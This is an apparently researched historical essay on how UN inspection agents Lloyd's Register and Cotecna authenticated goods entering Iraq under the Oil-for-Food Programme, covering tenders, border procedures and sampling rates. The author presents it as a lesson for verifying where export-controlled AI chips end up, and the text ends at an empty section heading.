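# Independent inspection of goods entering Iraq under Oil-for-Food, and what it implies for certifying AI chip shipments

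## The Oil-for-Food Programme and the task given to its border inspectors

The United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, which ran from December 1996 until 2003, let Iraq sell oil while under trade sanctions and spend the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The programme was designed so that the Iraqi government never held the money. Oil buyers paid into a UN-controlled escrow account, and the bank holding it paid Iraq's suppliers once their goods had reached the country.

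The UN hired private firms to station inspectors at Iraq's borders and check whether goods had arrived. Lloyd's Register of Britain did this until January 1999, and Cotecna of Switzerland did it afterwards. UN documents call these firms "inspection agents" and their confirmation that goods had arrived "authentication". Governments that restrict exports of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, now have a related problem. They need someone to confirm where the chips went once the exporter can no longer see them.

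### From sanctions to the first deliveries

Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 661, which banned most trade and financial dealings with Iraq but exempted medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. The 661 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, oversaw the ban. A military coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991, but the Council kept the sanctions in force pending Iraqi disarmament, and Iraq's twenty million people suffered greatly, as the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Interim Report* (2005) recounts. That committee, which investigated the programme in 2004 and 2005, is usually called the Volcker committee after its chairman, Paul Volcker.

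In 1991, the UN Security Council offered in Resolution 706 to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil, with the UN supervising what the money bought and who received it. Iraq refused, saying the terms infringed its sovereignty. The Council made a new offer on 14 April 1995 in *Iraq, U.N. Doc. S/RES/986 (1995)*, which allowed Iraq to sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days for an initial 180 days. Iraq again refused at first, but agreed in early 1996 to negotiate. The UN's Legal Counsel, Hans Corell, and the Iraqi ambassador Abdul Amir al-Anbari signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 May 1996. The Secretary-General, Boutros-Ghali (1996), sent the text to the Council the same day in *Letter dated 20 May 1996 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*.

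The memorandum let Iraq's government draw up the list of goods, pick most of the suppliers and sign contracts with them directly. The Volcker committee noted that many people trace much of what later went wrong to this discretion.

About two-thirds of the oil money was for goods, with 53 percent of the total set aside for central and southern Iraq and 13 percent for the three Kurdish governorates in the north. The rest covered compensation for victims of the war over Kuwait, weapons inspections and administration. The fees of the agents who inspected Iraq's imports came out of the same oil account, but the UN chose the firm and held the contract.

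The first oil left Iraq in December 1996 and the first goods arrived in March 1997. The Council had called the programme temporary, but it ran for seven years. The Council renewed it twelve times, more than doubled the ceiling on oil sales in February 1998 and abolished the ceiling in December 1999. Iraq sold more than $64.2 billion of oil under the programme. About $32.6 billion of that paid for goods for the centre and south, and UN agencies spent about $6.1 billion on goods for the north.

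### A contract from signature to payment

The 661 Committee adopted its working procedures in August 1996, and its chairman forwarded them to the Council in *Letter dated 8 August 1996 from the Chairman of the Security Council Committee* (Eitel, 1996). Together with the memorandum, they set out the following path for an ordinary government purchase.

1. The Iraqi government wrote a distribution plan for each six-month period, with a list of the goods it meant to buy. The Secretary-General approved the plan.
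2. An Iraqi ministry agreed a contract with a supplier of its choice.
3. The supplier's home government submitted the contract to the 661 Committee and named the border point where the goods would enter Iraq.
4. Experts in the UN Secretariat examined the contract, in particular its price, checked the goods against the list, and reported to the Committee.
5. The Committee approved the contract unless a member objected. Members had two business days for food and medicine and seven days for everything else.
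6. The Central Bank of Iraq asked the bank that held the escrow account, Banque Nationale de Paris, to open a letter of credit, which is a bank's binding promise to pay against specified documents. The Secretary-General had to agree.
7. The supplier shipped the goods to the named entry point, where the inspection agent authenticated them.
8. The bank paid the supplier when it had the usual commercial papers, a copy of the Committee's letter of approval, and the Secretary-General's confirmation of arrival, which rested on the agent's.

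Step 5 was slower in practice than on paper. The United States and Britain put many contracts on hold, often because Iraq might have used the goods for military purposes. The effect of a refusal depended on the goods. If the Committee found a food or medicine contract out of order, the supplier could still ship but could not be paid from the escrow account. Other goods could not enter Iraq without the Committee's consent.

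Two UN Secretariat departments ran the programme at first, one handling sanctions and contracts and the other relief. In October 1997 Secretary-General Kofi Annan put both functions under a new body, the Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP), headed by Benon Sevan. The Security Council later exempted classes of routine goods from the 661 Committee's review, and from May 2002 only items with a possible military use needed it. Under these 2002 rules, the OIP had ten working days to review and register an application before it went to the UN's weapons inspectors. The border check stayed in place throughout these changes.

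Nobody in this chain saw both the price and the goods and had the job of comparing them. The experts in New York read the contracts without seeing the goods, and the agents, who saw at least some of the goods, had no say on price. This mattered a great deal once Iraq began to demand kickbacks, secret payments that suppliers usually recovered by inflating the contract price.

### What the agents had to confirm

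Under UN Security Council Resolution 986, money could leave the account for a shipment only after the Secretary-General received "authenticated confirmation that the exported goods concerned have arrived in Iraq". The entire inspection contract stemmed from this requirement.

Under the memorandum that Boutros-Ghali forwarded, the agents were to compare the arriving goods with the shipping papers (such as bills of lading and manifests) and the documents that the 661 Committee had issued. Under the Committee's procedures, as Eitel transmitted them, the agent was then to add its confirmation to a copy of the approval letter and a copy of the invoice, and inform the Secretary-General within 24 hours.

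Authentication was the inspection agent's confirmation that goods had arrived at an approved entry point and matched the UN-approved contract. It was only one of the conditions for paying the supplier. *Authentication*, a page of guidance for suppliers from the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, explains that if a supplier shipped approved goods before its letter of credit existed, the agents would still authenticate them, but the supplier would not be paid until the bank opened the credit. A supplier with a valid letter of credit could also lack authentication, since the guidance ruled it out for unapproved items, goods at the wrong entry point and goods shipped after the approval letter had expired.

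The memorandum authorised the agents to count and weigh goods, judge quality by eye, take samples and, when necessary, order laboratory tests. They were to use these powers where the confirmation required them, but neither text obliged them to open a set share of loads or to test any particular product. This looseness caused trouble. In April 1999, three months into Cotecna's work, OIP told the firm by fax that quantity and quality inspections, and the firm's liability for them, still accounted for most of their correspondence. The fax is among the exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The United Nations' Management and Oversight of the Oil-for-Food Program* (2005).

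It is also unclear what the agents could do with a bad shipment. Under the memorandum, they reported lesser irregularities, such as missing goods, and the buyer and seller settled them through ordinary commercial claims. If an irregularity was "of serious concern", the agents were to hold the shipment until the 661 Committee gave guidance. Yet Pruniaux (2004), a senior vice president of Cotecna, told a US House subcommittee in *Prepared Statement of André E. Pruniaux* that his firm could withhold authentication but could not detain goods. He was defending his employer and had reason to describe its powers narrowly. Still, whatever the memorandum provided, a few dozen foreign civilians at an Iraqi border post could not have stopped a truck that Iraqi officials wanted through, and their main leverage was withholding the authentication that suppliers needed to get paid.

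### Work that fell outside authentication

Inspection firms sell several services that outsiders easily confuse with this one, and later critics often assumed the agents were providing those other services.

In a pre-shipment inspection, an inspector visits the factory or warehouse in the exporting country and checks the goods against the buyer's specification before loading, to keep defective goods from being shipped. The UN's agents worked at Iraq's border instead, and Pruniaux said the UN had expressly asked Cotecna not to act as a commercial inspection company for Iraq's imports. When Iraqi ministries complained about poor goods, OIP and Cotecna urged them to provide for their own commercial inspectors in their contracts.

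Price verification means judging whether the contract price is fair for the goods. Under the 661 Committee's procedures, this was the job of the Secretariat's experts, so an inspection agent could correctly authenticate a consignment priced at twice its market value. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) describes the Secretariat's experts as customs experts whose superiors expected them to look for fraud and deception. They worked in the Department of Political Affairs, the UN's sanctions department, until OIP took over.

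The agents had no power of customs interdiction, which is the search of traffic for prohibited goods. They examined "986 goods", or programme goods, which were bought under Resolution 986 and paid for from the escrow account. Iraq also received what Pruniaux called a vast stream of "661 goods", imports that the 661 Committee had allowed but that private parties financed. Cotecna had no authority to inspect these, or to board a ship or search a truck to check whether its cargo was lawful. A multinational naval force intercepted vessels in the Gulf, and the Security Council otherwise relied on exporting states to police what left their territory. Pruniaux said weapons could have crossed the land borders because nobody there was carrying out security inspections. In his view, the Council could have told the agents to examine every import but chose not to.

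An inspector's coverage is the share of all relevant traffic that reaches the inspector. Coverage of programme goods depended on carriers stopping at the agents' post, while coverage of everything else entering Iraq was zero by design.

Under the memorandum, UN observers inside Iraq, separate from the border agents, were to find out whether supplies reached the population fairly. They drew on market information and sample surveys for food, and on visits to hospitals and clinics for medical supplies. They were also to confirm that infrastructure equipment reached its planned destination and served its intended purpose. If the agents authenticated a generator at the border, for example, the observers were responsible for checking whether it later ran a water plant or a barracks.

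### The wider scheme of 1992

The UN had earlier planned to give its inspectors a broader task. Under the 1991 oil-sale resolutions, it ran a tender for an inspection firm, and in February 1992 it accepted the lowest bid, from Cotecna. The scheme included price verification and pre-shipment inspection, so one firm could have judged what the goods were worth and examined them before they left the exporter. Iraq rejected the resolutions, and the UN and Cotecna never signed a contract.

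The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Second Interim Report* (2005) records that when Iraq agreed to the programme in 1996, Cotecna's founder, Elie Massey, asked the UN to confirm that the 1992 award still stood. The UN instead opened a new tender for a smaller job. It sent a request for proposals, dated 22 July, to seventeen companies in nine countries and gave them eight days to reply. It wanted thirty-two agents at three entry points for six months to authenticate goods on arrival. The UN gave the contract to Lloyd's Register.

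The reduction made sense if the other checks were reliable. Secretariat experts would examine prices, and Iraq, as the buyer, would look after quality. But a government that collects kickbacks through its suppliers wants high prices, so it has no reason to guard against overpricing. After 1996 no independent firm was responsible for valuing the goods.

### The entry points

Suppliers could bring programme goods into Iraq only through crossings where the agents were stationed. The 1996 tender covered three posts. There were four by the next tender, in October 1998, and a fifth opened in November 2002.

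| Entry point | Route into Iraq |
|---|---|
| Umm Qasr | Port on the Persian Gulf |
| Trebil | Road from Jordan |
| Al-Walid | Road from Syria |
| Zakho | Road from Turkey |
| Ar'ar (from November 2002) | Road from Saudi Arabia |

Cotecna kept between 54 and 67 inspectors at these sites. The guidance from the UN Office of the Iraq Programme made suppliers responsible for telling their transport companies to report in person to the agents. The system's only means of bringing trucks to the inspectors was a condition of payment, which the supplier failed to meet if the driver took another road or drove past the post.

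### Goods for the north

That incentive did not apply to every purchase. Because of Saddam Hussein's hostility to the Kurds, the UN itself ran the programme in the governorates of Dohuk, Erbil and Suleimaniyah. Nine bodies, including UNICEF, the World Food Programme and the World Health Organization, bought and distributed goods there. In testimony published by the U.S. Senate, a former OIP customs expert divided the contracts he handled into "humanitarian goods", which the Iraqi government bought, and "agency goods", which these bodies bought.

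Goods bought by the Iraqi government and goods bought by UN agencies for the north entered Iraq under the same border rules, but their suppliers were paid differently. Under the letter of credit for a government purchase, the supplier's payment depended on the agent's confirmation. For the north, the Secretary-General provided a share of the oil revenue to the UN's humanitarian programme, and payment for what the agencies bought with it did not depend on that confirmation. A supplier to UNICEF therefore had less to lose if its driver failed to stop at the border post.

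The distinction between the two depended on who bought the goods, not where they were going. The memorandum allowed the Iraqi government to buy standard foods and medicines in bulk for the whole country, because that might be cheaper, and the UN then deducted the cost of the northern share from the agencies' allocation. Flour bound for Erbil could therefore be a government purchase, and its supplier would be paid only after a signature at the border.

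## Lloyd's Register, 1996 to January 1999

Lloyd's Register was inspecting cargo bound for Iraq before the UN hired it. From 1994, shipping companies paid the British firm to examine their goods ashore at the Jordanian port of Aqaba, so that the naval force enforcing the sanctions did not have to search their ships at sea. Lloyd's reported on this work to the 661 Committee, and British officials thought it did the job well. It stayed at Aqaba until December 2000, according to Al Bawaba's *Official* (2001).

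This record gave the firm an early lead. On 13 March 1996, two months before Iraq signed the memorandum with the UN, Lloyd's faxed a proposal for the border work to Britain's mission to the UN. On 4 April Joseph Stephanides, who ran the sanctions branch of the UN's Department of Political Affairs, told a British official that other companies were approaching him but that he would have to turn them down because he trusted Lloyd's. In May the mission commented on a revised draft and advised Lloyd's not to suggest that the UN had officially approached the firm, since competitors might complain. The Independent Inquiry Committee reconstructed these events from interviews and the firm's files.

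### The 1996 tender

In early June the Iraq Steering Committee, a group of senior UN officials whom Boutros-Ghali had appointed to set up the programme, decided that firms should compete for the contract. The UN considered bids from five companies. Bureau Veritas of France bid lowest, at about $4.3 million for six months, and Lloyd's was next at $5.4 million. UN rules favoured the lowest acceptable bidder, so the procurement department recommended Veritas.

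Stephanides objected in a memorandum of 6 August. He argued that more than half of the inspectors Veritas proposed had links to the region, and that Lloyd's had staff with customs experience and a record of work on the Iraq sanctions. He also wrote that Veritas planned to use "risk analysis" to choose which consignments to inspect, whereas the UN wanted every consignment inspected. This would have been a serious defect if true, because each shipment needed its own confirmation. Allan Robertson, the officer in charge of procurement, replied two days later that Veritas's plans for checking quantity and quality complied with the tender. He saw little difference between the nationalities of the two firms' inspectors, and Veritas had offered to replace any candidate the UN did not want.

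Stephanides also went back to the British, telling a diplomat that a competitor looked likely to win, describing the price gap, and saying how far Lloyd's would have to cut its price. UN procurement rules forbade him to disclose a bid's prospects to anyone outside the organisation. In a letter dated 8 August, the British ambassador told Chinmaya Gharekhan, who chaired the Steering Committee, that Lloyd's would do the work for $4.5 million. That was $900,000 less than its bid but about $200,000 more than Veritas had asked.

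The Steering Committee met on 9, 12 and 13 August and objected to Veritas because it was French. The UN had already given the escrow account to Banque Nationale de Paris and one of the posts overseeing oil sales to a French national. The committee's members thought it unacceptable to give a French company the goods inspections as well, and some members of the Security Council agreed. Joseph Connor, the head of UN management, said he had not known nationality was an issue in awarding contracts. Gharekhan answered that everything about the programme was political.

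Hans Corell, the UN's Legal Counsel, showed the Steering Committee how it could choose Lloyd's. Financial Rule 110.21 let the UN pass over the lowest acceptable bidder if "the interests of the Organization" required it, as long as the UN recorded its reasons in writing. The UN could therefore reject every bid and negotiate with one firm. According to the notes of the 12 August meeting, that firm "obviously should be Lloyd's", although the Committee could not say so explicitly. Corell preferred this approach to letting Lloyd's amend its bid, which the rules prohibited. He also told the members that Veritas would get the contract unless they decided that political considerations came first. They decided that political considerations did come first, and agreed to tell France afterwards.

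On 14 August Benon Sevan, who was then responsible for procurement and later ran OIP, ordered the department to reject all the bids. His only stated reason was that the Steering Committee had recommended it. An early draft of his order did not make clear which firm would get the contract, and procurement staff insisted on a sentence naming Lloyd's so the file would record who had chosen it. Alexander Yakovlev, the officer handling the tender, noted in the file that the order lacked the reasons Rule 110.21 required and that he was acting on strict instructions.

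Yakovlev is a compromised witness, since Volcker, in *Transcript Volcker Statement*, later identified him as the official suspected of soliciting a bribe from a bidder for the separate oil inspection contract. But the Steering Committee's own notes support his account of the Lloyd's award. Howard Earnshaw of Lloyd's also seems to have understood what was happening. When he received the fax rejecting his firm's bid, he wrote on the back that this appeared to be the first stage of giving Lloyd's the contract on political grounds, "or is it?" Lloyd's confirmed its price of $4.5 million on 20 August and signed on 30 August.

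In 2005 the Volcker committee found that the UN had broken its own financial and bidding rules and that the selection had been neither fair nor transparent. Rule 110.21 allowed the UN to consider its wider interests, but the committee objected that nobody had written down what those interests were and that a UN official had helped one bidder through that bidder's government.

Stephanides at first denied telling the British that Lloyd's had to lower its bid. In February 2005 he admitted seeking their help but called this a technical violation. He said the tender had already "collapsed" on 8 August, everyone involved knew of his contact, and he wanted only to get the UN the lowest price from a firm it had already chosen. The timing counts against him, because the ambassador's letter of 8 August referred to a decision still to be taken, and the Steering Committee needed three more meetings to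 reach it. The Volcker committee accepted that he sincerely thought Lloyd's the best firm and that high-ranking colleagues agreed. He nevertheless faced disciplinary proceedings, as The Washington Times (2005) reported, for his part in an award that more senior officials had made.

### The price without competition

The UN extended Lloyd's six-month contract several times without holding another tender. Over that period the firm raised its man-day rate (the price of one inspector for one day) by 46 percent, from $529 to $770. The Independent Inquiry Committee found repeated warnings about these extensions and rates in UN files. The Headquarters Committee on Contracts, which reviewed large purchases, recommended extensions in September 1997 and February 1998, but both times advised the UN to give "serious consideration" to re-bidding. In June 1998 the UN's external auditors asked OIP how it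 knew the rates were reasonable, and reminded it that Lloyd's had not been the lowest bidder for the original contract.

The procurement department was also worried, because it calculated that Lloyd's latest proposal would bring the contract's total cost increase to 90 percent. It warned the firm that it might have to reopen the competition. But the current extension expired on 30 June, and a proper tender would take months. The department and OIP therefore recommended one more extension, to 31 December 1998, for which Lloyd's charged about $7.8 million.

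Part of the larger bill paid for more inspectors. The 1996 tender had asked for thirty-two agents, while Lloyd's had fifty-four at the border in November 1998. At $770 a day, $7.8 million would pay for about 10,100 man-days, or fifty-five people for six months, which is close to that number. The first contract is harder to reconcile with its quoted rate of $529. For thirty-two agents over six months, $4.5 million also comes to nearly $770 a day, so the contract probably included start-up costs or a larger staff. The two rates may not have covered the same things.

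Lloyd's own later bid is better evidence that it was overcharging. When the UN held a new tender that autumn, the firm bid $676 a day, 12 percent less than it was then charging for the same work. It had been able to charge more because the UN could not let the contract lapse without stopping payments to Iraq's suppliers. Each extension was so short that officials needed to start preparing a tender almost immediately to have comfortable time to hold one, and for nearly two years they did not.

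### The withdrawal of 13 November 1998

By November 1998 Iraq had halted almost all the work of the UN's weapons inspectors, and the United States and Britain were preparing to bomb the country. The weapons inspectors left on 11 November on a "strong recommendation" from Washington (United Nations, *Press Briefing by Executive Chairman of UNSCOM*, 1998). The UN moved its non-essential humanitarian staff to Amman but told the press that supplies should keep arriving (United Nations briefing, 1998). A day later Benon Sevan announced that about fifty international staff would stay in Baghdad to keep observing the programme (*Statement by Benon Sevan*, 1998).

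At 7:15 a.m. New York time on Friday 13 November, Sevan learned by telephone that Lloyd's was immediately withdrawing its fifty-four staff from all four border posts. The firm had not consulted the UN. In a statement read at the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1998), Sevan warned that the bank would be unable to pay suppliers. When a reporter asked whether food shipments had stopped, the spokesman, Fred Eckhard, said he understood that any food going into Iraq would not be paid for, and that he did not expect many deliveries under those conditions.

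After the inspectors left, goods could still cross the border, but suppliers had to decide whether to deliver them without being paid. The sums at stake grew quickly because food had been arriving at an average of about 12,000 tonnes a day. The United Nations (1998) reported that more than 7.5 million tonnes arrived between March 1997 and late November 1998.

Sevan consulted the 661 Committee that day and sent its chairman an "Oil-for-Food Interim Authentication Plan". The Volcker committee describes this as a contingency plan for authenticating incoming goods, but does not say who would have signed for them. Sevan could hardly have decided that alone, because both the memorandum with Iraq and the 661 Committee's procedures assigned the task to independent inspection agents. Elie Massey of Cotecna, which had just bid for Lloyd's contract, faxed an offer of help from Geneva on 14 November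 and got no reply. The UN had little time to test its plan, since Lloyd's inspectors were returning to their posts by 16 November. The interruption lasted about three days, too short to do much harm to a programme that delivered goods in bulk.

Lloyd's left because of security concerns, and the Volcker committee quotes no fuller defence from the firm. The danger was real. The Independent reported that British Tornado jets had orders to join bombing raids that weekend, although the raids did not go ahead. The UN had itself just moved staff out of Iraq, so it could not easily argue that a remote border post was safe.

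### The second withdrawal

A month later Lloyd's withdrew inspectors again, and this time the air strikes went ahead. On the morning of 16 December, New York time, it told the UN that it was withdrawing from Umm Qasr, Al-Walid and Trebil, although Sevan later dated the departure to the 15th. The United Nations' *Statement by the Spokesman of the Secretary-General* (1998) records that Lloyd's kept its inspectors at Zakho, on the Turkish border. The UN had 133 international staff in Baghdad that day and 232 in the north. It told those in Baghdad to move into its offices at the Canal Hotel, and on 18 December, during the air strikes, it relocated staff to Amman.

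The effect on deliveries is clearer in December than in November. On 20 December, Sevan reported that more than a hundred trucks were backed up at Al-Walid and Trebil, carrying wheat, medicines, milk powder, detergent and oil industry spare parts (*Statement by Benon V. Sevan*, 1998). One ship was unloading grain at Umm Qasr, and another was waiting outside the port for the inspectors. He asked Lloyd's to send the inspectors back immediately.

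Iraq's oil exports never stopped. Saybolt, the Dutch firm that monitored them for the UN, kept its staff on duty throughout, so money continued to enter the escrow account while the goods it was meant to buy stood at the border. Saybolt's staff worked at two sites, Ceyhan in Turkey and a loading platform at Mina al-Bakr. They faced different risks from Lloyd's staff, so their staying does not prove that Lloyd's was too cautious.

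### Staff safety and the flow of payments

Lloyd's had a duty to protect its employees, and the UN could not reasonably expect civilians to stay at their posts during an air campaign so that suppliers could be paid. In November the UN complained that the firm had given no warning. Even a day's notice would have let OIP tell suppliers to hold back their trucks, or ask the 661 Committee to accept another signatory before the staff left.

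Sevan signed the December statement as both head of the Iraq programme and United Nations Security Coordinator, so he had to weigh staff safety against deliveries when he decided where UN personnel should be. Lloyd's made that decision for the border inspectors, and it was accountable to its employees but not to the Iraqis waiting for wheat. The programme had made payment depend on Lloyd's alone, even though the firm was free to leave.

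The firm's nationality may have made matters worse. The Steering Committee had preferred a British company to a French one for political balance, but two years later Britain was preparing to attack Iraq, while France opposed military action. Nobody at Lloyd's is on record citing the firm's nationality as a reason to leave, but inspectors working for a British firm had more cause than most to fear reprisals.

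The UN could have depended less on Lloyd's, though this would have weakened the check somewhat. It could have let goods in and had agents authenticate them later, but by then the flour might have been eaten and the medicines distributed to hospitals. It could have authorised its own staff to sign instead, but they too were leaving for Amman. Keeping a second firm on standby would have meant paying it to have trained people nearby. The UN faced the same problem again in 2003, when war drove out Cotecna's inspectors as well.

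The Volcker committee judged that the November withdrawal hurt Lloyd's chances in the new tender, although a competitor had already underbid the firm. The UN told Cotecna on 11 December that it had won, so Lloyd's had already lost the tender when it pulled out for the second time, and had less commercial reason to keep people in danger. Cotecna could not deploy by the new year, so the UN extended Lloyd's contract one last time, to 31 January 1999.

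## A consignment at Umm Qasr, from arrival to payment

Cotecna's inspectors took over from Lloyd's on 1 February 1999. Umm Qasr was their only post that received goods by sea. One ship could carry goods for many contracts, so the inspectors there had to work out which cargo belonged to which contract before confirming that anything had arrived.

In this invented example, an Iraqi ministry buys 400 water pumps at $5,000 each. The supplier ships the first 200 in twenty containers, each holding ten crates with one pump per crate.

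### The sequence of checks

Inspectors checked the goods against a list made before the ship sailed. According to a guide to the procedure that Cotecna sent to senators, printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *A Review of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Program* (2004), OIP gave each contract a "Comm number" (communication number), and the supplier had to list every item, however small, with its quantity and unit value. Kulyk, who had been a customs expert at OIP, recalled in *Statement by Vernon P. Kulyk* (2005) that a contract could not just order "assorted spare parts", because the inspectors needed a separate line for each part. OIP entered these lines in a database and copied them to the entry point named in the approval letter. For security reasons, the other entry points could not see them.

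The following sequence comes from the guide, the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Payment Information* and Arthur Ventham's *Submission into Cotecna Inspections S.A*. Ventham, a former Australian customs officer, worked for Cotecna at Umm Qasr in early 2003.

1. The carrier reported to the inspectors with a copy of the approval letter and at least three copies of the packing list, invoice, bill of lading and manifest.
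2. The inspectors checked that OIP had approved the contract, that the approval letter was still valid, and that it named Umm Qasr.
3. They compared the goods and quantities in the shipping papers with the lines in the database.
4. They used the captain's loading manifest to find the containers on the ship, chose some to open, and took samples of any food for laboratory tests.
5. The port team wrote a discharge summary, and a separate data team entered it in the database.
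6. The team leader or deputy issued a shipment inspection report and an authentication sheet drawn from it, and sent both to OIP.
7. OIP staff in New York checked the sheet against the contract's lines and sent a standard confirmation to the UN Treasury.
8. The Treasury told the bank to pay, and the bank checked the confirmation along with the supplier's own papers.

The UN told suppliers to allow ten business days from arrival for the inspectors and OIP to post the result, another ten for the confirmation to reach the bank, and up to seven for the bank's review. At Umm Qasr, the first ten days began once the ship had berthed and the goods were available for inspection. The pump supplier could therefore wait more than five weeks from that point, plus whatever time the bank needed to pay.

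Step 2 was less strict than it looked. Pruniaux said suppliers routinely presented goods at the wrong post or with expired letters. He said that OIP, despite its own guidance, usually told the inspectors to go ahead while it corrected the paperwork, because it did not want to slow deliveries. When goods arrived at the wrong post, the inspectors there had no copy of the contract's lines to check them against until OIP sent one from New York.

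### Part deliveries, bulk cargo and special cases

The pump supplier has delivered half its order. If the contract and letter of credit allow payment by instalments, it gets $1 million for the first 200 pumps, and the other 200 remain outstanding in the database. If they do not, the supplier waits for payment until the order is complete.

Inspectors therefore had to keep a running count for each line of a contract, and a miscount could affect the supplier's payment. At Zakho in 2003, Ventham found many contracts still open although everything had arrived. In one example he gave, six generators each came with six spare flywheels, but the inspector recorded six flywheels instead of thirty-six. An undercount like this delays payment to an honest supplier, while an overcount could lead to payment for goods that never came. Ventham described only undercounts. He reported them to Cotecna's management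 and believed nothing was done.

Bulk cargo, such as grain or cooking fat, had no crates to count or open. For vegetable ghee, Ventham's team collected weighbridge dockets for the tanker trucks that had loaded at the port and compared them with the ship's daily discharge manifest. For other bulk liquids, they collected load sheets from the berth. Inspectors can learn much more about a well-mixed tank from one sample than about a shipment of pumps from one crate. Quantity was harder to check for bulk cargo, because the inspectors' figure was only as reliable as the weighbridge and the people running it.

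OIP's customs experts wrote special procedures for unusual contracts. Kulyk described one for two Rolls-Royce turbines that had to be sent from Iraq to Scotland for repair and then returned. Inspectors watched workers remove and crate the turbines, made sure the crates were sealed, and checked the seals in Scotland. They visited during the repairs, oversaw the repacking, checked the seals again in Iraq, and watched the turbines run. This gave much better evidence than a single border inspection, but it took several visits in two countries for one contract.

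### How much of the cargo the inspectors looked at

Robert Massey, Cotecna's chief executive, testified under oath to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his firm visually checked all programme goods and examined a random 10 percent more closely. Other accounts, including two from Cotecna, describe the 10 percent differently.

| Account | What the 10 percent was a share of | The rest |
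|---|---|---|
| Cotecna's guide, from the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations | Delivered goods | Document checks |
| Pruniaux, October 2004 | The number of consignments | Document checks |
| Massey, to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, February 2005 | All programme goods, chosen at random | Visual check |
| Ventham, on early 2003 | Containers in each contract's shipment, rounded up | Left unopened |

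Most of this evidence suggests that the bulk of the goods were cleared on their documents alone. The guide states that authentication for the other 90 percent was based on documents. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme told suppliers that the agents examined all the documentation and "may" also examine the cargo. During his week at Al-Walid, on the Syrian border, Ventham processed about 200 trucks and had to examine the goods in only one consignment, three new fire engines. Massey's statement could still be true if a "visual check" included looking at a closed container on the quay, which would confirm that a container had arrived but reveal very little about its contents.

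In its guide, Cotecna defends its 10 percent inspection rate by noting that customs services typically inspect 3 percent of imports. But Ventham pointed out that most customs services choose what to inspect by assessing risk. Three percent chosen on good information can catch more than 10 percent chosen at random. Pruniaux said OIP had agreed to Cotecna's method and briefed the 661 Committee on it, so the firm did not set its own standard in secret.

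### What a 10 percent sample catches

Suppose that five of the 200 crates in the example hold the wrong goods, and the inspectors open twenty crates at random. These numbers are illustrative. For a shipment of N crates, of which K are bad, the chance that n opened crates include none of the bad ones is

P(miss) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The shipment passes if all five bad crates are among the 180 that stay closed, so the formula reduces to

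(180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.59

The inspectors have a 59 percent chance of missing all five bad crates. The chance of missing every bad crate would be 90 percent if there were only one and 11 percent if there were twenty. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, they would have to open ninety crates, nearly half the shipment.

Random sampling works better against a supplier who cheats repeatedly. If the supplier put five bad crates into each of ten such shipments, the chance of escaping detection in all ten would be about half a percent. This would deter a supplier who expected to lose future business once caught, but one who expected only to replace the bad crates would have less to fear.

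The chance of missing the bad crates also depends on which version of the 10 percent rule applied. If Cotecna examined one consignment in ten, and opened a tenth of the crates in each of those, it would miss all five bad crates about 96 percent of the time. Under the rule Ventham described, inspectors opened one container from a shipment of one to ten, two from a shipment of eleven to twenty, and so on, so they would open two of the twenty containers of pumps. If the five bad crates were in five different containers, and the inspectors looked into every crate in the two they opened, they would miss all five 55 percent of the time. If all five were in one container, that would rise to 90 percent, so a supplier hiding something would do best to pack it together.

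These figures assume that inspectors are equally likely to open any crate or container. If the importer or the port can influence the choice, the formula no longer applies. Port workers who know which crates are bad could stack them where the inspectors cannot reach, or move them out before the inspectors arrive. Inspectors would then be certain to miss them, however many of the accessible crates they opened. If the port did this with half of such shipments, the overall chance of a miss would rise from 59 to 79 percent. Inspectors can protect themselves by choosing from a complete list, keeping the choice secret until the last moment, and insisting on opening the crates they picked.

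Iraqi port workers had opportunities to interfere because they unloaded the ships, sometimes with no inspector present. But by Ventham's account the inspectors chose the containers, and he did not accuse the port staff of steering their choice. A bribed inspector would bias the sample in the same way. In the House Committee on International Relations' *The United Nations Oil-for-Food Program* (2005), a subcommittee chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, said that several witnesses had told his staff that Cotecna inspectors took bribes. He did not name the witnesses or the inspectors in his opening statement, so the allegation is weak evidence. Massey had testified a month earlier that he knew of no illegal payments by suppliers to anyone at Cotecna.

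### One month to start

Cotecna signed its contract on 31 December 1998 and had one month to prepare. Pruniaux told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Cotecna found the recently evacuated posts in disarray, with a large backlog of documents. There were no standard operating procedures, although the programme had been running for two years. Cotecna proposed methods, OIP accepted or rejected them, and the firm wrote up the results as its own procedures. The UN did not always amend the contract to match, which made it hard for an outsider to tell what Cotecna had promised to do.

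The UN also required Cotecna to use the UN's existing database instead of the system the firm had planned to use. The database ran on Lotus Notes, an office program for e-mail and shared records. Pruniaux said that copying data between the servers in Iraq and New York often took days, and that staff had to start again when the system crashed. Inspectors often faxed 2,000 or more authentication sheets to New York in a night. At a minute a sheet, that would take one telephone line more than thirty-three hours, so the figure probably covers several machines or all the posts together. According to Cotecna's guide, the sheets went by e-mail, but the guide may describe a later stage of the programme.

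Slow copying also made the records hard to audit. There were more than 30,000 contracts, some with several thousand deliveries, and Pruniaux said it could take hours to trace one delivery by hand. He had said in his earlier statement that Cotecna authenticated goods worth $29.2 billion and that nobody had proved any authentication wrong. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone trying to prove an error would have had to work through the same records.

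The inspectors lived at their posts in desert heat, with sandstorms and sometimes contaminated water. At first they worked for five months and then took one month off. According to Kulyk, this schedule caused a lot of tension, and productivity rose after Cotecna adopted his recommendation of shorter stints. Inspectors later got fifteen days' leave for every two and a half months of work. Cotecna told senators that it employed 85 inspectors, while the UN paid for at most 67 at a time, so the firm paid for some of the relief staff itself.

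### The Larsen report of 1999

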